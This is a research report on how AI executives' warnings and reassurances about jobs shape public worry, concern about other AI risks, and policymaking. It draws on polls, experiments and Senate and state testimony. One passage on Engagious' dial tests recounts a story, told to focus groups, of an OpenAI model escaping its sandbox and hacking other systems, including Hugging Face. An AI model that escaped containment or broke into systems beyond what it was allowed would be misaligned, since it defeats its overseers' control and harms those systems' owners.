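A warning that barely moves opinion in an experiment could still matter if people hear it often. Suppose that each warning raises the share of people expecting job losses by *a* percentage points, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many warnings, the total effect approaches:

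total effect = *a* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If a warning adds two points and half of any effect wears off each week, people who hear one warning a month would end up about two points gloomier than if they had heard none. If they hear one a day, about 91% of the effect remains from one day to the next, and the total is about 21 points, more than enough to explain the rise in Quinnipiac's polls. That total is probably too high, because the hundredth warning probably has less effect than the first. But the calculation shows why small effects in experiments are consistent with a large change in public opinion.

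People in control groups have already heard warnings about AI and jobs. In the experiment with the invented politician, for example, most of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Researchers can therefore measure only the effect of one more warning, which is probably smaller than the effect of the first ones.

The timing is also consistent with warnings raising worry. Amodei's interview with Axios, his January essay and Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about white-collar tasks all came between Quinnipiac's two polls. But if the effect of warnings wore off as fast as in the example, worry should have dropped within weeks of any real lull in warnings. Either people kept hearing warnings, the effects last longer than in the example, or something else drives the worry.

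Age differences suggest that executives' warnings in the news were not the main cause. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. It rose by three points among people aged 50 to 64, who had started at 69 percent and had less room to move. But it rose by only five points among people over 65, who had the lowest starting point, 58 percent. Older people generally follow the news more closely, so if the warnings were the main cause, their views should have changed at least as much as young people's.

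Young people have better reason to worry. Their employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, and unemployment among new graduates has risen. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55 percent of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI, 24 points more than in 2021. The wider public is also worried about the job market. In a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October, Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, found a sharp increase in concern that people who want work can't get it. They suggest that fear of AI may be lowering confidence before AI takes many jobs. The reverse is also possible, since people who can't find work may blame AI for a slowdown that has other causes.

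Even a few job losses can alarm many people. Berkowitz cites a poll from August in which more than a quarter of young adults had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If one worker in a thousand had lost a job to AI, too few to show up clearly in national statistics, someone who knows 150 workers would have about a 14 percent chance of knowing at least one of them. AI washing would raise that figure, because people usually hear the employer's explanation for why a friend lost her job.

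### What workers learn from using AI

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. If they are right, the United States will lose about 32 million of its roughly 160 million jobs by March 2028, a forecast at least as pessimistic as Amodei's.

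Workers' estimates vary widely. Among those who don't use AI at work, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, so a pessimistic minority pulls the average up. Hartley and colleagues also compare the average with the 16 to 18 percent chance that workers give of losing their job for any reason. But that chance is for one year, and a 20 percent risk over two years is only about 11 percent a year. Even at that rate, AI would account for well over half of the job-loss risk that workers perceive.

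The researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or on the rate at which people left work, and concluded that workers' fears "are not borne out". That conclusion is too strong, because past data can't refute a forecast that runs to 2028. But the finding does show that workers' fears did not come from seeing mass layoffs in their own occupations.

Hartley and colleagues argue that workers learn from using the technology. Workers who use AI on the job estimate their risk at 25 percent, compared with 18 percent among those who don't. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, each additional ten hours of weekly use is associated with a risk estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Workers with above-average fear are more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Nearly half of less fearful workers use it for writing, compared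 with about a third of the more fearful.

Gallup found a similar pattern. In most of its surveys between 2023 and 2026, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as others to report acute concern about displacement. Fortune (2026) reported in April that frequent use of AI at work and alarm about being replaced were growing together.

In a randomised experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, by contrast, participants felt no more at risk after using ChatGPT. But they used it in July 2023 for only three tasks: improving an email, judging two arguments and answering questions about a text. Hartley's least fearful workers use AI for similar tasks. Half an hour with a 2023 chatbot is also very different from watching a 2026 model write most of the code in one's own job. Cause and effect may also be reversed in the surveys, because people who fear for their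 jobs may use AI more to keep up.

The spread of AI use explains little of the recent rise in worry. By Hartley's figures, the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from about 30 percent in early 2025 to the mid-to-high 30s, then levelled off. Users rate the risk seven points higher than non-users do, so if use rose by seven points, the extra users would raise the average by about half a point (0.07 × 7). Personal experience can explain a larger rise only if people who already used AI became more afraid of it, either because they used it more or because it improved. Gallup polling supports the second possibility. Americans have become less likely to think that AI is worse than people at several tasks, with drops of seven points for driving a car and six points for giving financial advice.

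This explanation is awkward for AI companies, because every improvement they sell to employers also shows employees what the product can do. An executive's assurance that AI will assist programmers is less convincing when those programmers can watch it finish their work.

### Distrust of AI companies

Trust in AI companies was low before executives began to disagree publicly about jobs. In 2023, 23 percent of American adults trusted the companies to put safety over profits, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of surveys by the nonprofit Sentience Institute. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, only 5 percent said yes in both 2025 and 2026. The share who said no rose from 37 to 47 percent, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54 to 46 percent. Most of the new distrust seems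 to come from people who previously had no opinion.

Distrust alone can't explain why people began to expect job losses, but it helps explain why they kept expecting them. A listener who thinks executives will say whatever suits them may still believe a warning, because it sounds like an admission, and dismiss a reassurance as advertising. Some of Amodei's critics dismiss his warnings as marketing too, but most of these critics follow the industry closely. If many people listen this way, one executive's warning has more effect than another's reassurance.

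Distrust may also turn worry into anger. TechEquity cites Gallup figures showing that excitement about AI among Gen Z workers fell by 14 points between 2025 and 2026, while the share who feel angry about it rose by nine points, to 31 percent. Jeffrey's experiment suggests that anger at unfairness changes policy preferences but fear alone does not. If so, a company that reassures people without addressing who gains from AI would be responding to the less politically important complaint.

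Politics affects even people's answers about their own jobs. In Annenberg's survey, about half of employed Democrats were worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with about three in ten Republicans. Differences in occupation might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Some people who are asked about their jobs may be expressing distrust of the companies, or of the government that is supposed to regulate those companies.

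Demand for AI regulation has risen less than worry. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, while the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points. The five-point rise is barely larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. This pattern matches the experiments, where warnings also raised worry more easily than they changed policy preferences. But when three-quarters of people already give the same answer, the question can't measure much further growth in demand, and it doesn't distinguish between wanting protection for workers and wanting safety rules for AI models.

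## Whether reassurance about jobs changes concern about other AI risks

When a company reassures people about jobs, they might also worry less about AI's other dangers, or they might pay more attention to dangers such as cyberattacks. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by reassuring randomly chosen people about jobs and then asking how much they worry about misuse, misinformation, loss of control and concentration of power. The evidence therefore has to come from psychologists' theories of worry, experiments with alarming messages, and campaigners' attempts to lead audiences from one AI risk to another.

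### Four possible effects

A reassurance about jobs could make people calmer about AI in general. Paul Slovic and other psychologists have found that people often judge a technology by whether it gives them a good or bad feeling, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, tends to rate its dangers as high and its benefits as low, although a technology can have plenty of both. If a reassurance about jobs makes readers feel better about AI, they should also worry less about cyberattacks and runaway systems, even if the text mentions neither. This would be spillover, in which concern about one risk moves in the same direction as concern about another.

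People who are reassured about jobs could reason their way to less concern about other AI risks. A programmer who hears that AI can't do her job may infer that it is probably also too weak to escape its makers. But this inference follows only from reassurances that stress AI's limits. Reassurances based on history, such as comparisons to electricity, can make AI sound enormously powerful, so they could raise her concern about other risks even if they calm her just as much about jobs.

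Worry could also move from jobs to other AI risks. Weber (2006), writing about why global warming frightened so few people, described people's capacity for worry as limited, an idea known as the finite pool of worry. She traced it to Linville and Fischer (1991), who studied a slightly different question and proposed that people prefer to spread out emotional events because their emotional resources are limited and recover with time. If the pool exists, someone who stops worrying about her job has more capacity to worry about deepfakes or rogue AI. That would be a form of attention displacement, in which concern about one risk rises because concern about another has fallen.

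People might also judge each risk on its own. Weber says Slovic reduced people's judgements of 81 hazards to two dimensions. "Dread" is high for hazards that people can't control and could be catastrophic, such as nuclear accidents. "Unknown risk" is high for new hazards whose harm is hard to detect, such as radiation. Losing a job is bad but familiar, whereas an AI system that nobody can switch off should score high on both dimensions. Evidence that companies are still hiring doesn't change how such a system scores, so a listener could accept it and remain just as afraid of rogue AI.

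Finally, reassurance could breed distrust. Take a listener who thinks there is an even chance that an AI company is candid. She expects a candid company to reassure people about jobs 40 percent of the time, since the news is sometimes bad, and a company that isn't candid to do so 90 percent of the time. After she hears a reassurance, the chance that the company is candid falls to:

0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

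A listener who trusts an AI company less after it reassures her about jobs should also give less weight to its assurances about cyberattacks, and her concern about those should rise. But if her trust had started at 10 percent, the reassurance would have lowered it only to about 5 percent. Since most people already distrust AI companies, this effect is probably small for most listeners and larger for the minority who trusted them.

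| Hypothesis | Concern about jobs | Concern about other AI risks | Concern about risks unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm spreads | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Worry moves | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| People judge risks separately | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reassurance breeds distrust | Unchanged or rises | Rises | Unchanged |

The last column helps distinguish two hypotheses that both predict more concern about other AI risks. People who shift their worry from jobs to something else could become more concerned about crime or climate change, whereas distrust of AI companies should raise concern only about AI.

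Average levels of concern can hide opposite reactions to reassurance about jobs. If half the listeners become calmer about all AI risks and the other half shift their worry from jobs to cyberattacks, average concern about cyberattacks may not change, and it will seem that people judge the risks separately.

### Attention is limited, but worry may not be

Weber's main evidence for the finite pool of worry comes from a study of Argentine farmers by Hansen and colleagues. In a farming exercise with two scenarios, the farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, climate, the cost of inputs and crop prices. When the second scenario added a forecast of a poor season, they worried more about climate and less about politics, though nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate.

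The farmers had not necessarily run out of worry, though. The political risk in the exercise included taxes, and a farmer who expects a poor harvest expects to have less income to tax, so politics may really have mattered less to them that season.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, noted that there was no conclusive evidence for the finite pool of worry. They found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to the virus and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The team had found the same for terrorism in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020).

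Similarly, people in Britain probably talked less about climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic without thinking it less serious. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 to 0.064 percent. If the tweets containing "covid", roughly 1.5 percent of the total, had simply been added to people's usual tweets, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143 percent.

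Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Newer and less familiar concerns could be easier to displace. Loss of control of AI is probably one of these for most people, so the climate results may understate how easily concern about it is displaced.

Economic worry may also be unusually likely to displace other concerns. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Whitmarsh and by Weber in which the 2008 recession reduced concern about climate change, and people expressed more doubt that it was real or severe. If fear for their livelihoods displaced concern about a distant danger then, relief about jobs might lead people to worry more about other AI risks now. This is the best precedent for that idea, but a recession costs people money as well as peace of mind, and a reassuring speech doesn't improve anyone's finances.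 *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, also describes the evidence for the finite pool of worry as mixed.

Attention can change how much people fear a risk even if they don't have a limited amount of worry to divide among risks. CU Boulder describes experiments in which the psychologist Leaf Van Boven found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening, while risks they were not attending to seemed less dangerous. An executive who reassures people about jobs also makes them think about AI, which might be enough to make its other dangers seem worse. If the reassurance instead ended the jobs debate, and AI dropped out of the news, people might worry less about all of AI's risks because they thought about them less.

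### Experiments with headlines about extinction

The closest experiments test the disputed claim that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited all participants through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

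Participants in three groups each read five headlines with a short text below each. One group read about existential risks, such as AI escaping human control, another about immediate risks, such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

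The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance, so the last column gives *p*-values that they adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
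| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

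The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but generally did not make them take present harms less seriously. The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This was the largest change in the table, but it just missed the significance threshold after adjustment. The same participants rated present harms as more likely, if anything, and the fall did not recur in the larger third study. Judging by the third study's *p*-values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales is unlikely.

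There is also weak evidence that the existential headlines affected views of present harms. On the five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by about half to two-thirds as much as ratings of its capability to cause existential harms, though only the first study's result held after the adjustment. People may have been updating their general view of how powerful AI is.

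Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Their data support a narrower claim, that people think immediate risks are likelier and that AI is more capable of causing them. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones, which is odd given that existential risks include human extinction and immediate ones include biased software. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 can't capture the difference, or people don't picture extinction vividly when they answer.

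Even so, this is good evidence against a strict finite pool of worry, in which any new worry has to push out an old one. It also gives some reason to doubt that reassuring people about jobs would make them worry more about other AI risks. If people can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, their concern about jobs may not be holding back other concerns.

The experiments tested how raising one concern affects others, so they don't show what happens when reassurance lowers one. People may add a fear without dropping any, yet worry less about other risks when they are reassured about one. The researchers also raised concern about extinction and measured concern about present harms. Changing concern about jobs and measuring concern about extinction could give a different result, because many more people find job loss believable than extinction.

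In Hoes and Gilardi's study, participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct sets, and Hoes and Gilardi count job losses among the immediate risks. If people group risks this way, reassurance about jobs might also reduce their concern about other immediate risks, such as misinformation, but not about existential risks, such as loss of control.

The headlines about AI's benefits were the closest thing to a reassurance. The article plots the answers of the group that read them, but its text includes no estimate of how the headlines changed people's ratings of risk. The data are public, so a researcher could easily calculate whether good news about AI made people less afraid of catastrophe. That would still not test reassurance about jobs, since people can believe that AI will cure diseases and also take their work.

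### Why a list of top concerns can't show displacement

Many polls ask people to name the AI risk that worries them most. Suppose that 40 percent name jobs, and after a year of reassuring speeches only 30 percent do. If everyone has to name one risk, the other answers must rise by a combined 10 points. A newspaper could truthfully report that concern had shifted from jobs to cyberattacks, even though nobody had become more worried about cyberattacks.

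The ten people in every hundred who changed their answer had each initially rated their worry about jobs at 8 out of 10 and their worry about cyberattacks at 7.

| What the reassurance did | Worry about jobs | Worry about cyberattacks | Top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reassurance | 8 | 7 | Jobs |
| People judged the risks separately | 6 | 7 | Cyberattacks |
| Calm spread | 5 | 6 | Cyberattacks |
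| Worry moved | 6 | 8 | Cyberattacks |

The poll results are identical in the last three rows. In one of them, people have become less worried about cyberattacks, yet the poll shows cyberattacks gaining ten points. Only separate ratings, in which a person can score every risk high or every risk low, distinguish these cases.

Surveys that let people pick several risks still make them choose between risks if the number of picks is fixed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, with 26.8 percent, followed by centralisation of power, with 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth, but only twentieth when experts rated how severe each risk would be. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so the two rankings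 also reflect different people's views.

This may also explain part of the optimistic speech's effect in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, where each person could give only two arguments, so anyone who left out job losses had room for another. The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, reported in June 2026, is a better model because it used separate groups of questions about the replacement of workers and the loss of human control, so participants could agree with both, one or neither.

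### From jobs to other dangers

Some campaigners think that people who worry about jobs can come to worry about other AI risks. Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want to mobilise the public behind policies against AI's dangers, including extinction, and they looked for the messages that would do this best. Trippenbach and one co-author are from the Seismic Foundation, and the other two work at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

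In a message test on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and messages about extinction the least. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

Because the method makes people choose between messages, a message about extinction can come last even if people find it convincing. The test also measured only which messages people preferred, not whether reading about jobs made participants more afraid of other risks.

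The researchers' other data are more suggestive. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and grouped them by their attitudes. One group, mostly white-collar workers who use AI enthusiastically, worried acutely about their own jobs, and in focus groups they described those worries as part of a wider story about losing control. Another group thought their own jobs fairly safe but worried about AI in warfare and politics, and about its effects on future generations. Convincing reassurance about work might ease some of the first group's wider worry, but it would do little for the second group, because their fears do not start with their own jobs.

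Focus groups also showed a weakness in the strategy. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked threats to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The company Engagious tested a sequence of AI risks in July and August 2026 using dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they react to each passage they hear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The most persuasive script began with current problems, including jobs and data centres, then covered a recent incident, future catastrophes and finally regulation.

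In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, talk of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

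Engagious presents the sequence as a success, but the July result doesn't fit well with the idea that worry about jobs leads naturally to worry about catastrophe. The company had planned from the start to win credibility with everyday concerns and then use it to introduce larger ones, but this was not enough until it added a real incident. People seem to have judged the danger of runaway AI on evidence about runaway AI, as the hypothesis of separate judgement predicts. The August script also changed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the comparison can't isolate the incident's effect.

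Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script. Participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. This fits the first half of the distrust hypothesis, but Engagious does not report the second half, that hearing the script made participants more worried about other risks. In its published findings, Engagious does not name a sponsor or say how many people took part, and the stated theme is how to build support for safety rules. The findings are a useful record of what small groups said, but they can't show how common those reactions are.

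Reassurance about jobs may affect support for regulation less than both campaigns assume. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they feared future catastrophes. These appear to include government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis. If support for such rules does not depend on fear of catastrophe, reassuring people about jobs might not weaken that support.

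### Whether AI worries compete or reinforce each other

The view that AI worries compete for attention became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how society judges existential risks, reports that a Nature editorial that year told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". Critics including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru suspected that companies raised distant dangers to distract from harms they were already causing. But Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention, so at least one AI company found the argument useful too.

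Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for the future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes now.
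3. So it distracts from those harms.

They question both premises. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than warnings of extinction. Many people who weren't executives also signed the best-known warning. Even if such warnings did attract money, some of it could go towards fixing current problems. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, so this rebuttal also comes from an interested party.

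The argument concerns both what individuals worry about and what governments and the press take up. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments answer the question about individuals but not the one about governments and the press, because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, whatever voters feel. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", a recommendation that goes beyond his data.

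People who think worries about different AI risks reinforce each other point to environmental politics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and his co-authors note that air quality, biodiversity and energy security began as separate issues and eventually became a single cause. They expect AI's harms to combine in a similar way, though they call the analogy a heuristic, not a prediction. For example, they say public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and liability rules that also help against catastrophic risks.

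That example works because the same measures address both dangers. Job loss fits much less well because the usual remedies (retraining, wage insurance and income support) don't make a dangerous model safer. A movement that began with jobs could win everything it asked for without changing how companies test their systems. The researchers concede that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at shallow measures such as age restrictions on chatbots.

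Weber's work suggests that risks can compete through action as well as worry. She describes a "single action bias", in which people who have done one thing about a danger tend not to do a second, because the first has relieved their anxiety. Farmers worried about climate change, for example, would change their production, pricing or lobbying, but seldom more than one. A voter who sees her government set up a retraining fund might feel that it has dealt with AI. If so, reassurance that comes with a promise of help could reduce demand for safety rules even if her view of other AI risks stayed the same.

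If worries about AI compete for attention, reassuring people about jobs should help those who want attention for bias, deepfakes or rogue AI. If the worries reinforce one another, the same reassurance removes a reason to care about AI, and campaigners for safety rules have as much to lose from it as trade unions do. The evidence on individuals leans towards worries reinforcing one another or people judging each risk separately, but no one has shown that this pattern holds when a worry shrinks.

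### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiment needs a message that lowers concern about jobs, because otherwise it can't show how such a drop affects anything else. Arntz and colleagues' scientific text lowered that concern in 2019, but researchers would have to test an updated version first. They would then randomly assign participants to one of five groups.

| Group | What participants read | Purpose |
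|---|---|---|
| Control | A text unrelated to AI | Baseline |
| Limits | An economist explains that AI can't do most jobs | Reassurance that makes AI seem weaker |
| History | The same economist explains that AI is powerful but will create new jobs | Reassurance that makes AI seem strong |
| Company | An AI company's chief executive gives the history text | Effect of an interested speaker |
| Warning | An economist forecasts large job losses | Whether rises and falls in worry have mirror-image effects |

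All participants would rate the same risks a week before reading and again afterward, scoring each one separately from 0 to 10 in random order. The risks would be jobs in general, the participant's own job, misuse, misinformation, loss of control and concentration of power, along with two risks unrelated to AI, such as crime and a pandemic. Participants would also rate how capable they think AI is and how much they trust AI companies. Separate questions would measure demand for income support and retraining, and demand for mandatory safety testing.

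If reassurance about jobs also calms people about other AI risks, ratings of those risks should fall in the groups where concern about jobs falls. If they fall only after the text about AI's limits, people are probably reasoning from AI's abilities rather than following a feeling. If worry shifts from jobs to other risks, ratings of those risks, including crime or a pandemic, should rise. If reassurance causes distrust, the rise should appear mainly when the reassurance comes from a chief executive, and trust in the companies should also fall.

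Showing that people judge risks separately is harder, because a statistically insignificant result can simply mean that the study was too small. Researchers should decide in advance what size of change would be too small to matter, such as 0.2 points, and conclude that people judge the risks separately only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit in either direction.

Arntz and colleagues' text lowered concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.38 points on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2.5. If concern about other risks fell by half as much, the change would be about 0.19 points. The study would need about 2,800 people in each group, or 14,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Asking everyone the same questions a week earlier would reduce these numbers, because people's later answers could be compared with their earlier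 ones. If the earlier and later ratings had a correlation of 0.7, the study would need roughly half as many people, about 1,400 in each group and 7,000 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies.

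## How company messages reach policymakers

Legislators and officials see the same headlines as everyone else, but AI companies can also reach them directly. Executives testify at hearings and brief lawmakers in smaller meetings, and lobbyists ask for changes to bills. Witnesses from outside the industry also cite company research, and super PACs spend money to support or oppose candidates.

A company's forecast can also reach a legislature without anyone from the company presenting it. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill to count jobs lost to AI. In the announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), Hawley said experts projected that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. He named no experts, but Dario Amodei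 had given Axios the same range and five-year limit that May. If Amodei was Hawley's source, Hawley attributed to experts a forecast made by the head of a company that sells AI.

The effect of lobbying is easiest to see when a bill changes. In mid-2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which sets safety rules for companies that build the most advanced AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but with lighter duties for developers than the legislature had approved. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed a clash between pressure from the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

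Policymakers may not respond to company messages the way the public does. A voter can worry about jobs and cyberattacks at the same time, but a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings, and Congress passes only a small fraction of the bills its members introduce. Policymakers also hear mostly from organised groups. AI companies and trade unions can afford staff in Washington, but a graduate who can't find a first job usually has nobody there to represent them. Legislators pay attention to voters too, so one who believes a company's reassurance may still act because her constituents doubt it.

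### Testimony in the Senate, 2023 to 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Leach marked passages of one to six lines in 15 hours of testimony and grouped them into recurring themes. Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, which supplied ten of sixteen participants. But the appendix lists 21 witnesses, and their affiliations are more mixed.

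| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 8 |
| Researchers and former staff with a past or second tie to the industry | 5 |
| Academics with no listed industry tie | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Technology companies supplied 38 percent of the witnesses, or 62 percent if the second row counts as industry. That row includes Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public call to pause training of the most powerful AI systems, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified as an insider. Neither represented the companies. The list includes no trade unionists, and none of the six hearings was mainly about work.

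Leach found that industry witnesses and senators both assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that its development by American companies was a way to protect American values and keep ahead of China.

Some senators dropped the qualifications that witnesses had attached to their claims. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. But the most extravagant figure came from an academic, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had also signed the call for a pause. He put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the US stock market.

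The belief that nobody can stop AI also seems to have weakened the effect of warnings. Altman told the senators that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But Blumenthal dismissed a pause because he didn't think it would happen, and compared AI development to a gold rush. Similarly, legislators who think they can't influence how fast companies automate work will mostly look for ways to help workers adapt.

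Leach infers that the industry shaped how senators understood AI, and writes that senators took up some ideas after industry representatives had set them out. Some of the quotations run in the opposite order. William Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons also raised the spread of Chinese values at the first hearing, while Leach's clearest industry example, a chief executive's warning against copying Chinese regulation, comes from the fifth. Senators and executives may both have taken these ideas from older debates about the internet. Leach's study is good evidence that the two groups thought alike, but it only weakly supports the claim that one persuaded the other.

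### State committees and "future of work" papers

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports, mostly between 2023 and 2025. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed AI's benefits in each of nine areas, such as health and education, with a separate score for risks. For government services, the 18 reports scored a combined 30 out of 36 for benefits and 21 out of 36 for risks. None of the reports mentioned any risks in agriculture.

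The researchers then checked the reports against the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them research.

| Risk | Documents in the repository that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41 percent | 44 percent |
| Concentration of power and unfairly shared benefits | 41 percent | 16 percent |
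| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57 percent | 16 percent |
| Loss of human agency | 33 percent | 5 percent |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48 percent | 0 percent |

The article's text gives 13 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, but 16 fits better, since three reports out of 18 is 16.7 percent.

These figures may not mean that worry about jobs crowded out attention to severe risks. A state runs schools and employment services, so its committee will tend to look for problems those services can address. The comparison is also uneven, because the repository's documents were chosen for classifying risks, while the committees had many other tasks and some of their reports were only five pages long. A fairer test would be whether committees that mentioned jobs were less likely than the others to mention cyberattacks, but only three reports mentioned cyberattacks, so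 the result would largely be due to chance.

Companies were well represented among the people the committees heard from. New Jersey's committee called for public engagement and inclusivity, yet 19 of its 35 outside contributors came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Committees often treated AI as unavoidable, and Migineishvili and colleagues found that they rarely raised the option of slowing or refusing its adoption. Illinois compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine to show how large the change would be. The committees' most prominent proposed remedy was to teach people about AI.

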